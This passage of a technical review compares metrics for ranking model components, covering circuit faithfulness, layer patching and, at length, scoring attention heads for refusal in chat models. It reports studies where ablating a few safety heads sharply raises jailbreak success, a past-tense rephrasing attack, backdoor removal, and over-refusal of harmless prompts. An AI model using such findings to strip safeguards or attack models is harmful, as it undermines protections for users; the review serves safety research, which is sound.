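To test this, they selected 100 pairs of circuits from the search experiment that differed in $Q$ by at least 0.5 points and that KL misranked on both the validation and the test prompts. They restored the full model's original signals on some connections outside the circuits and left the other replacements in place. For each pair, they tried ten random selections of connections to restore at each of five sizes. They looked for selections that corrected the ranking on the validation prompts, then checked these on the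 test prompts.

In 96 of the 100 pairs, including 49 of the 50 originally misranked under resampling, at least one selection corrected the ranking on both sets. In 60 pairs, restoring about 5% of the eligible groups of connections, typically the excluded inputs to a single component, was enough.

The experiment shows that the surrounding signals can determine which circuit scores higher. Distorted signals may not have caused all 96 errors, though, because up to 50 attempts per pair give a ranking many chances to flip. Running the same search on correctly ranked pairs would show how often restoration reverses a ranking that was already right. Restored signals can also supply information that the circuit couldn't compute itself, so Geng and colleagues use restoration to diagnose the problem, not as a new faithfulness score.

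### Choosing layers and heads to replace

Research on reducing the compute that models use also tests metrics, since a bad choice of components lowers the resulting model's performance. Kangaslahti, Geuter and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Layer Patching in Model Size Interpolation*, started with a small model trained to imitate a larger one and replaced its layers one by one with layers from the larger model. At each step, their algorithm chose the replacement that gave the lowest forward KL from the large model's output to the mixed model's, using 64 text samples.

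They report that KL worked better than cosine distance for this purpose. They also compared the algorithm's order with 200 random orders, scoring each by its average accuracy on ten tasks across all the intermediate models. The KL-based order beat every random order for Qwen3-4B and Pythia-6.9B, and all but one for Qwen3-8B. For Llama-3.2-3B, the method worked well only after they made it replace the first layer first.

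Perplexity predicted task accuracy less well. For the Qwen models, replacing layers from last to first gave the lowest perplexity on Wikipedia text, but the best random order gave clearly higher task accuracy.

Two closely related metrics can lead to different orders for replacing a model's layers. Kangaslahti and colleagues tested all 64 combinations of replaced and original layers in the small model DistilGPT2, and found a correlation of 0.955 between KL and perplexity when both were measured on the same text. They then scored all 720 possible orders by the area under the perplexity curve, where lower is better. The order with the lowest total KL scored 0.824, while the best order scored 0.713. Part of the gap may come from measuring KL and perplexity on different texts in this comparison, but a better search for low KL couldn't have closed it, because no order had a lower total KL.

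Ranking the layers once, before replacing any, gave different results from recomputing KL after every step, so the effect of replacing a layer depends on which others have already been replaced. This is also a reason to test a ranking of heads by altering the top $k$ components together instead of adding up their individual scores.

Li, Tai and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?*, studied which heads can use the same attention weights for every text. Halfway through training a 124-million-parameter model, they replaced the attention weights of selected heads with averages over a sample of texts and then continued training. They compared several ways of selecting the heads. One measured how much a head's attention weights varied between texts, another used the KL between each attention row and its average, and a third used cosine similarity in the residual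 stream. (This KL compares attention patterns, not the model's output distributions.)

The best score depended on when the damage was measured. Cosine similarity was better than attention variance at predicting the immediate increase in loss from replacing one head. After further training, however, the heads chosen by variance gave lower perplexity than those chosen by cosine similarity or KL. An ablation experiment involves no further training, so the immediate loss is the more relevant test for it.

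Li and colleagues also replaced randomly chosen heads, with the same number in each layer as in the variance-based selection. When they replaced a quarter of all heads, perplexity rose nearly twice as much with the random selection, so the variance score contained information beyond how many heads to replace in each layer. But it was not a good guide to which heads to remove entirely, and a score based on how sensitive the loss is to each head's output led to lower perplexity. Heads with steady attention patterns can still be useful because they continue to move information between tokens.

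### Whether circuits reproduce the model's errors

A circuit that explains a model's behaviour should also explain its mistakes. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) measured how often circuits gave the same answer as the full model, separately for prompts the model got right and prompts it got wrong. The table shows their results for the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small with mean ablation. A value of 1 in the second column means the circuit has the same average logit difference as the full model.

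| Circuit | Normalised logit difference | Correct answers matched | Errors matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found by hand (26 heads) | 0.956 | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| ACDC (402 connections) | 1.167 | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| EAP-IG (6,498 connections) | 0.987 | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| Edge Pruning (256–268 connections) | 1.486 | 98.3% | 11.4% |

The three automated methods all used KL divergence from the full model's output, measured on prompts the model gets wrong as well as those it gets right. But the model makes so few errors on this task that they contribute little to an average. In one test set of 26,000 prompts, it made 225 errors, or 0.9%. A circuit that failed to reproduce 85% of them would lose only about 0.7 percentage points of overall agreement with the model.

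Giving errors half of the weight during an ACDC search raised the share of the model's errors that the circuit matched from 9.3% to 37.0%, but lowered the share of correct answers it matched from 98.7% to 91.0%. A circuit can match more errors just by choosing the wrong name more often. In some tests, shifting the output towards the repeated name reproduced at least as many errors as using replacement values designed for error prompts. Any claimed improvement in matching errors therefore needs to be compared with the effect of such a shift.

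Zhang and colleagues found components that explained many of the errors. They added 63 attention outputs to the hand-found circuit, each from a particular head at a particular token position. On the set of 26,000 prompts, the share of matched errors rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, and the share of matched correct answers fell by 0.41 percentage points. The extension did better than both random additions of similar size and a simple shift in the output. It matched about 137 more errors and 106 fewer correct answers, so a single figure for overall agreement would have barely changed.

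Results on other tasks were more mixed. On the Python documentation task with mean ablation, an EAP-IG circuit matched 69.4% of errors and 65.6% of correct answers. Some gaps between correct answers and errors on other tasks arose because models tend to make errors when two answers have similar logits, and a small disturbance can change such answers. For Llama-3.1 8B on difficult science questions, a circuit with 2% of the connections matched 80.0% of correct answers and 54.9% of errors, but it matched 46.7% of the correct answers whose logits were as close as those of the errors. On the indirect-object task, the gap remained after adjusting for how close the logits were.

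### Rankings under changed inputs

A ranking is robust if it stays similar and keeps predicting behaviour when researchers use new prompts, wording or random seeds, or make other reasonable changes. They can measure similarity using the rank correlation and top-$k$ overlap between two versions of the same metric's ranking. But low overlap doesn't necessarily mean that the model works differently under the new conditions.

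*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with a copying task, in which the model has to predict "D" after a sequence such as "A B C D … A B C". The researchers divided the tokens into four groups by how often they occurred in the training data and added a fifth, mixed group. They ran ACDC three times for each group in each of five Pythia models, from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which gave 75 circuits.

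The circuits differed between groups, and those for rare tokens were larger. But connections found for only one group also helped on the others. In the four larger models, the connections shared by most groups alone recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Repeated runs on the same group also found different connections that performed the same function. A smaller study of subject-verb agreement gave similar results.

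To check that their tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small transformers to either copy from the prompt or recall a memorised answer, depending on a cue. The tests detected differences in both structure and function between the circuits for copying and recall. The tests could still have missed small differences between the token groups, or differences at particular token positions.

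The same check works for a ranking of heads. Researchers can select the top $k$ heads using one set of prompts and alter them on another. If the heads selected using either set affect behaviour equally on both, low overlap between the two selections matters less.

This test has to keep only the components or connections that the search selected. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that keeping every outgoing connection of each selected component, instead of only the selected connections, raised a circuit's accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. Keeping the extra connections can make very different circuits look equally good.

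The evidence covers the four kinds of change unevenly:

| What changes | Relevant evidence | What it leaves uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Geng and colleagues score circuits on one set of prompts and test behaviour on another | Both sets have the same format |
| Wording | Wu and colleagues found almost no overlap between circuits for two groups of sentence templates in GPT-2 small | Whether circuits found with one template work on the other |
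| Random seeds | Bayat Makou and colleagues found different connections with similar functions in repeated runs | Whether this holds for tasks beyond copying and grammar |
| Alteration | Li and Janson's rankings of heads and MLP layers changed with the replacement value | Which ranking best predicts behaviour |

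## Scoring attention heads for their effect on refusal

Refusal is a harder test for a metric than the indirect-object task, partly because a response can turn harmful well after it begins. Zhou et al. (ICLR 2025) tried to find the heads responsible for refusal without generating full responses, using one score based on output distributions and another based on internal representations. They tested two chat models from 2023, Llama-2-7b-chat and Vicuna-7b-v1.5, which share a base model.

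### Ships and Sahara

For one harmful request $q$ and one head $h$, Ships, the output-based score, is the forward KL

$$\mathrm{Ships}(q,h) = \mathrm{KL}\big(P(\cdot\mid q)\,\Vert\,P_{-h}(\cdot\mid q)\big)$$

where $P$ is the original model's distribution for the first token of its response and $P_{-h}$ is the distribution after the ablation. For a whole set of requests, Zhou and colleagues use the sum of principal angles between activations before and after the ablation, a score that can miss an equal loss of refusal on every request.

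The Sahara search procedure uses the angle score to build a group of heads. It starts with the highest-scoring head, then repeatedly rescores each remaining head together with those already chosen and adds the one that gives the highest score. It stops when the group reaches a set size, usually no more than five. Rescoring lets the search find heads that have a larger effect together, but it can still miss heads that compensate for each other, because neither scores highly in the first round.

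Both scores need only one run of the model per request and ablation, whereas generating a 128-token response takes 128 runs. This difference accounts for most of the reduction mentioned earlier, from about 850 GPU-hours to 6.

Zhou and colleagues ablated heads in two ways. One made a head weight all available tokens equally, so it still added something to the residual stream but no longer selected which tokens to draw from. The other left that selection intact but scaled the head's output down almost to zero, much like zero ablation.

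The simplest test was to ablate only the head with the highest KL on each request. When the ablation evened out that head's attention, the average attack success rate over three sets of harmful requests rose from 0.04 to 0.64 in Llama-2 and from 0.27 to 0.55 in Vicuna. A single head can therefore have a large effect on refusal, and KL can be used to find it.

Zhou and colleagues also generated responses with each of Llama-2's 1,024 heads ablated in turn. Most ablations had almost no effect on the success rate, and the same few heads mattered on two sets of requests. These results rank the heads by behaviour, without using KL or angle scores. Correlating them with each set of scores would be the most direct way to compare the two metrics.

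### Angles against KL

Zhou and colleagues instead ablated one to five heads selected by each score and compared how much attack success rose on two request sets, Malicious Instruct and JailbreakBench. Each cell in the table gives the rise on Malicious Instruct first, then on JailbreakBench.

| Model and ablation | Angles, mean over 1–5 heads | KL, mean over 1–5 heads | Angles, one head | KL, one head |
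|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, evened-out attention | +0.68, +0.63 | +0.46, +0.50 | +0.63, +0.58 | +0.66, +0.62 |
| Llama-2, scaled-down output | +0.02, 0.00 | +0.22, +0.30 | +0.01, −0.01 | +0.07, +0.03 |
| Vicuna, evened-out attention | +0.11, +0.33 | +0.20, +0.33 | +0.13, +0.24 | +0.17, +0.30 |
| Vicuna, scaled-down output | +0.13, +0.08 | +0.15, +0.10 | +0.11, +0.16 | +0.15, +0.09 |

The angle score has a higher mean than KL only for Llama-2 with evened-out attention. KL does much better for Llama-2 with scaled-down outputs, and the angle score never has the higher mean for Vicuna.

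These results don't show the effect of the metric alone, because the two selection methods also differ in other ways. The researchers chose heads separately for each request when using KL, but chose one group for the whole set of requests when using angles. This gives KL an advantage, since the heads are chosen for the same request on which the model is then tested. The angle score has a different advantage, because Sahara rescores the remaining heads after each choice, while KL scores each head on its own.

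When only one head is ablated, Sahara's rescoring has no effect, and KL does better in seven of the eight comparisons. Most of these differences are small, and choosing a different head for each request could explain them. On JailbreakBench, which has 100 harmful requests, a difference of 0.04 is about four requests.

On Llama-2, the angle score outperforms KL only when two or more heads are ablated, as the KL results drop at the second head. On Malicious Instruct, ablating the top head by KL raised attack success by 0.66, but ablating the top two raised it by only 0.28, and ablating the top five raised it by 0.56. Zhou and colleagues suggest that components tied to the prompt format may explain why success doesn't rise steadily as more heads are ablated. Another possibility is that ablating some high-KL heads together damages the model in general, because KL measures any change in the output.

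A fairer comparison would average the KL over all requests in a set, run the same greedy search once with that average and once with the angle score, and test the two resulting groups of heads on new requests. A second version could rank heads individually by each score. Comparing the two versions would separate the effect of the metric from the effect of the search.

The near-zero result from scaling down the outputs of heads chosen by angle needs a separate explanation. Zhou and colleagues argue that safety heads matter mainly because they extract information about the request, so evening out their attention does more harm than scaling down their outputs. They also found little overlap between the top ten heads under the two ablations. However, scaling down the outputs of heads chosen by KL did raise attack success, by up to 0.45 on JailbreakBench. This suggests that the angle score missed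 heads that mattered under this ablation, unless the relevant heads differ so much between requests that no single group would work.

### Whether any change weakens refusal

Ships measures the size of a change but not its direction, so using it to find safety heads requires an assumption about the direction. Zhou and colleagues reason that a chat model refuses different harmful requests similarly, and that ablating most heads changes little. They conclude that any deviation from the original distribution suggests a shift towards compliance.

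This is most plausible for a model such as Llama-2, which already refuses nearly every harmful request. Its refusal rate can hardly rise, so an ablation that changes whether it refuses almost certainly makes it comply. Vicuna complied with about a quarter of the requests before any ablation, so its refusal rate could move in either direction. Even in Llama-2, an ablation can change the wording of a refusal without making refusal less likely, as in the earlier three-head example, where the head with the highest KL had no effect on the chance of refusal.

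Zhou and colleagues' own results contain two counterexamples. Scaling down the outputs of the heads that most changed Llama-2's representations raised attack success by at most 0.03, even with five heads ablated. In another test, they ablated a safety head and gave the model a system prompt with conflicting instructions about harmful requests. The model sometimes repeated part of the system prompt instead of refusing or complying.

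Some ablations make a model refuse more. In *ASGUARD*, Park, Park and Kang (2025) studied an attack that rephrases a harmful request in the past tense, as if it were a question about history. They looked for heads that appeared only in circuits for successful attacks and set their outputs to zero. The table shows the attack success rate before and after.

| Model | Original | Heads ablated |
|---|---|---|
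| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 42% | 29% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 51% | 41% |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 38% | 34% |
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | 28% | 22% |

Ablating random heads lowered the rate by only about 1–2 points. The selected heads therefore seem to help the attack, and ablating them moves the model towards refusal. An unsigned score would not distinguish them from heads that support refusal.

### What the keyword judge counts

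Zhou and colleagues measured attack success with a list of about 40 words and phrases. They counted a response as a refusal if it contained any of them. The list includes clear signs of refusal such as "I cannot", but also "However", "illegal", "crime", "responsible" and "In fact". A response that gives dangerous instructions and then adds that they are illegal would count as a refusal.

The judge doesn't test whether a response would help someone do harm, so it can also err in the other direction, as a similar check did with the joke about a pizza-powered Tesla.

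The judge also counts a response as harmless if it contains heavily repeated text or is shorter than 32 tokens. These rules prevent a broken model from looking dangerous, but they also make it look safe. In the dataset-level tests, attack success typically peaked at around three ablated heads and then fell. Zhou and colleagues found that models with too many ablated heads could produce nonsense, so the fall doesn't show that ablating a fourth or fifth head restored refusal.

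The researchers extended the phrase list after reading responses from ablated models, because ablation had changed the models' style. The extended list probably caught refusals that the original would have missed. But a list adapted to particular ablations may be less accurate for others, so comparisons between ablation methods depend partly on the phrase list.

A low rate is also ambiguous under a model-based judge. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used Llama Guard 3, a language model trained to classify unsafe text. When they ablated heads in Qwen-7B-Chat, the share of responses that began by apologising and expressing uncertainty about what the user meant rose from 0% with 50 heads ablated to 4% with 100, 36% with 150 and 46% with 200. These responses are harmless, but Huang and colleagues attribute them to confusion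 or incoherence, not to a recovery of safety.

To interpret an attack success rate, researchers should sort responses into at least three groups: refusals, answers that comply, and answers that do neither. If the rate falls while the last group grows, the ablation has probably damaged the model instead of making it safer.

### Measuring refusal with a sign

Researchers can avoid the assumption about direction by measuring refusal itself. The version of Ships in *SafeSeek*, which shares an author with the original study, does this:

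$$\frac1N \sum_{x} \max\big(0,\; P(\text{refusal}\mid x) - P_{-h}(\text{refusal}\mid x)\big)$$

where $N$ is the number of harmful requests. Unlike the original KL score, it ignores changes of wording.

The score also counts every rise in refusal as zero, which can make a neutral head look important. Suppose an ablation lowers the probability of refusal by 0.1 on half the requests and raises it by 0.1 on the other half. The average change is zero, but the score is 0.05. Without the maximum, the formula would give the average decrease in refusal, and a negative value would mean that removing the head strengthens refusal.

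Probability has another drawback here, because a well-trained model's probability of refusal is often close to 1. The refusal log-odds avoid this problem:

$$L = \ln\frac{p_R}{1-p_R}$$

Here $p_R$ is the total probability of the tokens that begin a refusal. The effect score is $L$ after the ablation minus $L$ before it. For heads A, B and C in the earlier example, the scores are 0, −2.6 and +1.6. The new wording does not affect the score, and the sign distinguishes the head that weakens refusal from the one that strengthens it.

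Log-odds differ most from probability as a metric when no single head is enough to change the response. If an ablation lowers $p_R$ from 0.9999 to 0.99, the probability falls by only about 0.01, but the log-odds fall by 4.6. The model still refuses almost every time, but the odds against refusal are about 100 times higher. Ablating a second head with a similar effect on the log-odds could make compliance about as likely as refusal.

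Log-odds still depend on which tokens the researcher counts as refusal. "I'm sorry" can begin a safety refusal, an admission that the model doesn't know the answer, or one of the confused responses from Qwen. A head that makes the model less certain of its knowledge could therefore look like a safety head. Researchers can check by computing the same score on harmless questions that the model can't answer. If the ablation changes the log-odds there as much as on harmful requests, the head isn't specific to safety. Researchers also need to score refusals that begin with "I" at a later token, as in the earlier "I cannot" example.

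### Projections and probes applied to heads

Scores based on internal directions don't require a list of tokens. Huang and colleagues compute a refusal direction $r$ by subtracting the model's average activation on harmless prompts from its average on harmful ones. They then score each head by what it writes along this direction at the last token of the request:

$$s_h = \frac{|O_h \cdot r|}{\lVert r\rVert}$$

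where $O_h$ is the head's output. Computing this score involves no ablation, so it measures what a head writes and not the effect of removing it. To check the effect, Huang and colleagues ablated the highest-scoring heads for each request and judged the responses. They tested Llama-2-7B-Chat, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Qwen-7B-Chat and Qwen2-7B-Instruct on 50 harmful requests. Ablating a moderate number of heads substantially increased the share of harmful responses.

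The absolute value in the formula discards the sign. A head that writes +3 along the refusal direction and one that writes −3 both score 3, though removing the first should weaken refusal and removing the second should strengthen it. Ablating the top-scoring heads together then mixes opposing effects. Keeping the sign would require no extra work, because the researcher has already computed the projection.

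The missing sign also limits what the score can show about attacks. Huang and colleagues added up the scores of the top eight heads in Llama-2 and found much lower totals on attack prompts than on the original harmful requests. They take this as evidence that attacks bypass the heads responsible for safety. But under one type of attack, the score of one head rose. Because the score is an absolute value, it can't show whether that head had a stronger effect towards refusal or towards compliance.

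Huang and colleagues also use their ranking to evaluate a training method that randomly switches off heads to spread refusal over more of them. After this training, ablating the top-ranked heads reduced safety less. This could mean that refusal had become more distributed, or that the ranking had become worse at identifying the important heads. Ablating heads chosen by a second score would help distinguish these explanations.

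Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, use a signed score. They studied reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, and trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to estimate the probability of refusal from the model's internal state. The probe was over 95% accurate on held-out examples. In several models with poor safety, the estimated probability stayed high through most of the reasoning but dropped sharply over the last few tokens before the answer.

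To find the heads behind this drop, Yin and colleagues gave the probe each head's output separately:

$$s_h = w^\top \Delta_h + b$$

Here $\Delta_h$ is what head $h$ adds to the residual stream just before the answer, and $w$ and $b$ are the probe's weights and bias. The probe gives log-odds before its final step converts them to a probability. A head that adds nothing scores $b$, not zero, so researchers should subtract $b$ before reading the sign. Subtracting $b$ doesn't change the ranking, because $b$ is the same for every head.

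A small share of heads had a strongly negative effect on refusal. Yin and colleagues call these refusal suppression heads, and report that ablating about 3% of heads could bring attack success below 10% in poorly aligned models. This is strong evidence that ablating a head on a harmful request can make the model less likely to comply. A KL score might have ranked the same heads highly, but someone relying on the Ships assumption would have mislabelled them as safety heads.

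The probe could have learned to recognise harmful topics instead of refusal, because its examples of refusal came from harmful requests and its examples of normal answers came from ordinary conversations. The sharp drop before the answer is some evidence against this, since the topic of the request doesn't change at that point, but the effect of the ablations on behaviour is better evidence. A stricter check would include harmful requests that the model answers and harmless ones that it refuses.

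The head score also measures only direct contributions, so it misses a head that causes a refusal through later heads. Ablating the head and running the probe on the model's final state would include this indirect effect, but would require an extra run for each head.

### Tests on newer models

Park and colleagues reimplemented Sahara on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench. They ran only one search step, so the procedure ranked heads individually instead of building a group. The heads it marked as important were scattered through the model.

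Park and colleagues then compared the heads Sahara identified with two sets from their circuit analysis of the past-tense attack. The first set contained heads found in circuits for both successful and failed attacks, and the second contained heads found only in circuits for successful ones. Sahara's heads often overlapped with the first set but less often with the second. They conclude that Sahara is useful for finding general safety heads, while circuits are better for diagnosing a particular attack.

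This comparison is only suggestive, because they leave measuring the overlap to future work. They also marked every head with a score above zero. A sum of angles can't be negative, so this threshold excludes only heads that score exactly zero, and a long list will overlap with other lists partly by chance. Dividing the observed overlap by the overlap expected for random heads would account for this. Agreement between two lists also doesn't show whether the heads affect behaviour. To test that, researchers would have to ablate Sahara's heads in the newer model and read its responses.

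*SafeSeek* reports behavioural results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. It uses gradient descent rather than Ships to choose which components to remove, with a penalty for removing more than necessary. The table shows its results for the Llama model when the search could remove heads, neurons or both. Llama Guard 3 judged the responses, and MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

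| Components removed | Attack success, similar requests | Attack success, different benchmark | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8% | 7.9% | 69.7% |
| 8.89% of heads | 60.2% | 60.0% | 59.3% |
| 0.32% of neurons | 96.1% | 96.6% | 64.2% |
| 3.03% of heads and 0.79% of neurons | 96.9% | 81.5% | 64.2% |

Here, removing about 91 of the model's 1,024 heads raised attack success less than removing a very small share of its neurons, and lowered general knowledge more. In Llama-2, ablating a single head raised attack success by about 0.6. The studies used different judges, searches and ablations, so this difference doesn't prove that the newer model relies less on individual heads. But the comparison with neurons shows that a ranking of heads can omit the components that matter most, however good the metric is.

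*SafeSeek* also tested whether the components it identified could produce refusals on their own. With only 0.32% of heads and 1.38% of neurons left in place, the Llama model had an attack success rate of 0% on both sets of requests. But a model that refused every request would also score 0%, and one that produced only harmless nonsense might too. Testing the reduced model on harmless requests would show whether it can still distinguish them from harmful ones.

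All the models in these ablation tests have openly available weights, which researchers need to alter heads. Most have between 7 and 9 billion parameters. It is uncertain whether the largest current models concentrate refusal in a few heads.

### Over-refusal, general damage and late harm

A lower attack success rate can have side effects that a test on harmful requests doesn't reveal. Park and colleagues measured several of them when they ablated the attack-specific heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

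| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Success of past-tense attacks | 42% | 29% |
| Refusal of openly toxic prompts | 88.5% | 86.7% |
| Refusal of harmless prompts that look suspicious | 28.9% | 34.7% |
| MMLU score | 68.2% | 65.2% |

The ablation made the model more resistant to one attack and slightly less likely to refuse toxic prompts. It also made the model refuse more harmless requests and lowered its general knowledge. A single KL value on harmful requests could not separate these four effects.

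A model with a low attack success rate may still refuse too many harmless requests. When Park and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a mixture containing 30% refusals of past-tense requests, the attack success rate fell from 51% to 0%, and the model refused 98.5% of the difficult but harmless prompts. Researchers can detect this problem when ablating a head by computing the change in refusal log-odds on harmless requests. A rise means the model has become more likely to refuse them.

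Tests on ordinary tasks can show whether ablating a head causes general damage. Zhou and colleagues ran Llama-2 on five standard question-answering and reasoning tests after ablating safety heads and found little loss of performance, which supports their view that the heads mainly serve safety. Researchers can also compute KL on ordinary text. If ablating a head produces a high KL on both ordinary text and harmful requests, the head probably has a general function.

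*SafeSeek* gives an extreme example of damage from a different experiment, which tried to remove a backdoor, a hidden behaviour triggered by a particular phrase. One version of the method reduced the backdoor's success rate from 100% to 0%, but it did so by breaking the model as a whole. The model's score on school mathematics also fell to 0%, and its MMLU score fell to 25.9%, about what guessing would give on questions with four options.

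The next table summarises what each score can detect. The first five rows are for scores computed on harmful requests, at the end of the prompt.

| Score | Weakened refusal | Over-refusal | General damage | Harm late in a response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL (original Ships) | Yes, but mixed with other changes | No | Yes, but mixed with other changes | No |
| Principal angles | Only if requests are affected unevenly | No | Sometimes | No |
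| Fall in refusal probability (*SafeSeek*'s Ships) | Yes, unless refusal stays near 1 | No | May look like weakened refusal | No |
| Refusal log-odds | Yes | Only on harmless requests | May look like weakened refusal | Only if scored at later tokens |
| Signed projection or probe | Yes, if the direction is right | Only on harmless requests | Not reliably | Only if scored at later tokens |
| Judged responses to harmful requests | Yes | No | Only if the judge has a category for it | Yes, up to the length generated |
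| Refusal rate on harmless requests | No | Yes | Not reliably | No |
| Tests of general ability | No | Sometimes | Yes | No |

Harm that appears late in a response is the hardest to predict from a single run. A model may start to comply and then correct itself, or start with a warning and then give harmful details. Zhou and colleagues tested the first case by making Llama-2 begin every response with an affirmative phrase. The table gives the attack success rates for the original model and for each kind of ablation.

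| Requests | Original model | Evened-out attention | Scaled-down output |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 0.35 | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| JailbreakBench | 0.47 | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| Malicious Instruct | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.40 |

Even after an affirmative opening, the original model avoided a harmful response more than half the time. Evening out the attention of safety heads made this much less common, so these heads seem to affect later corrections as well as the initial decision to refuse. The original Ships score can't measure this effect because it uses only the first token's distribution. The keyword judge registers many corrections because "However" is on its list, but it also registers the word in responses that remain harmful.

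Researchers can extend the faster scores by giving the original and ablated models the same partly compliant response and computing the refusal log-odds at each later token. Ablating a head that helps the model switch from complying to refusing should then change the score at the points where the original model would switch. Researchers still need to test the highest-scoring heads on sufficiently long generated responses, because a limit of 128 tokens can cut off both a late refusal and harmful instructions that follow a long introduction.
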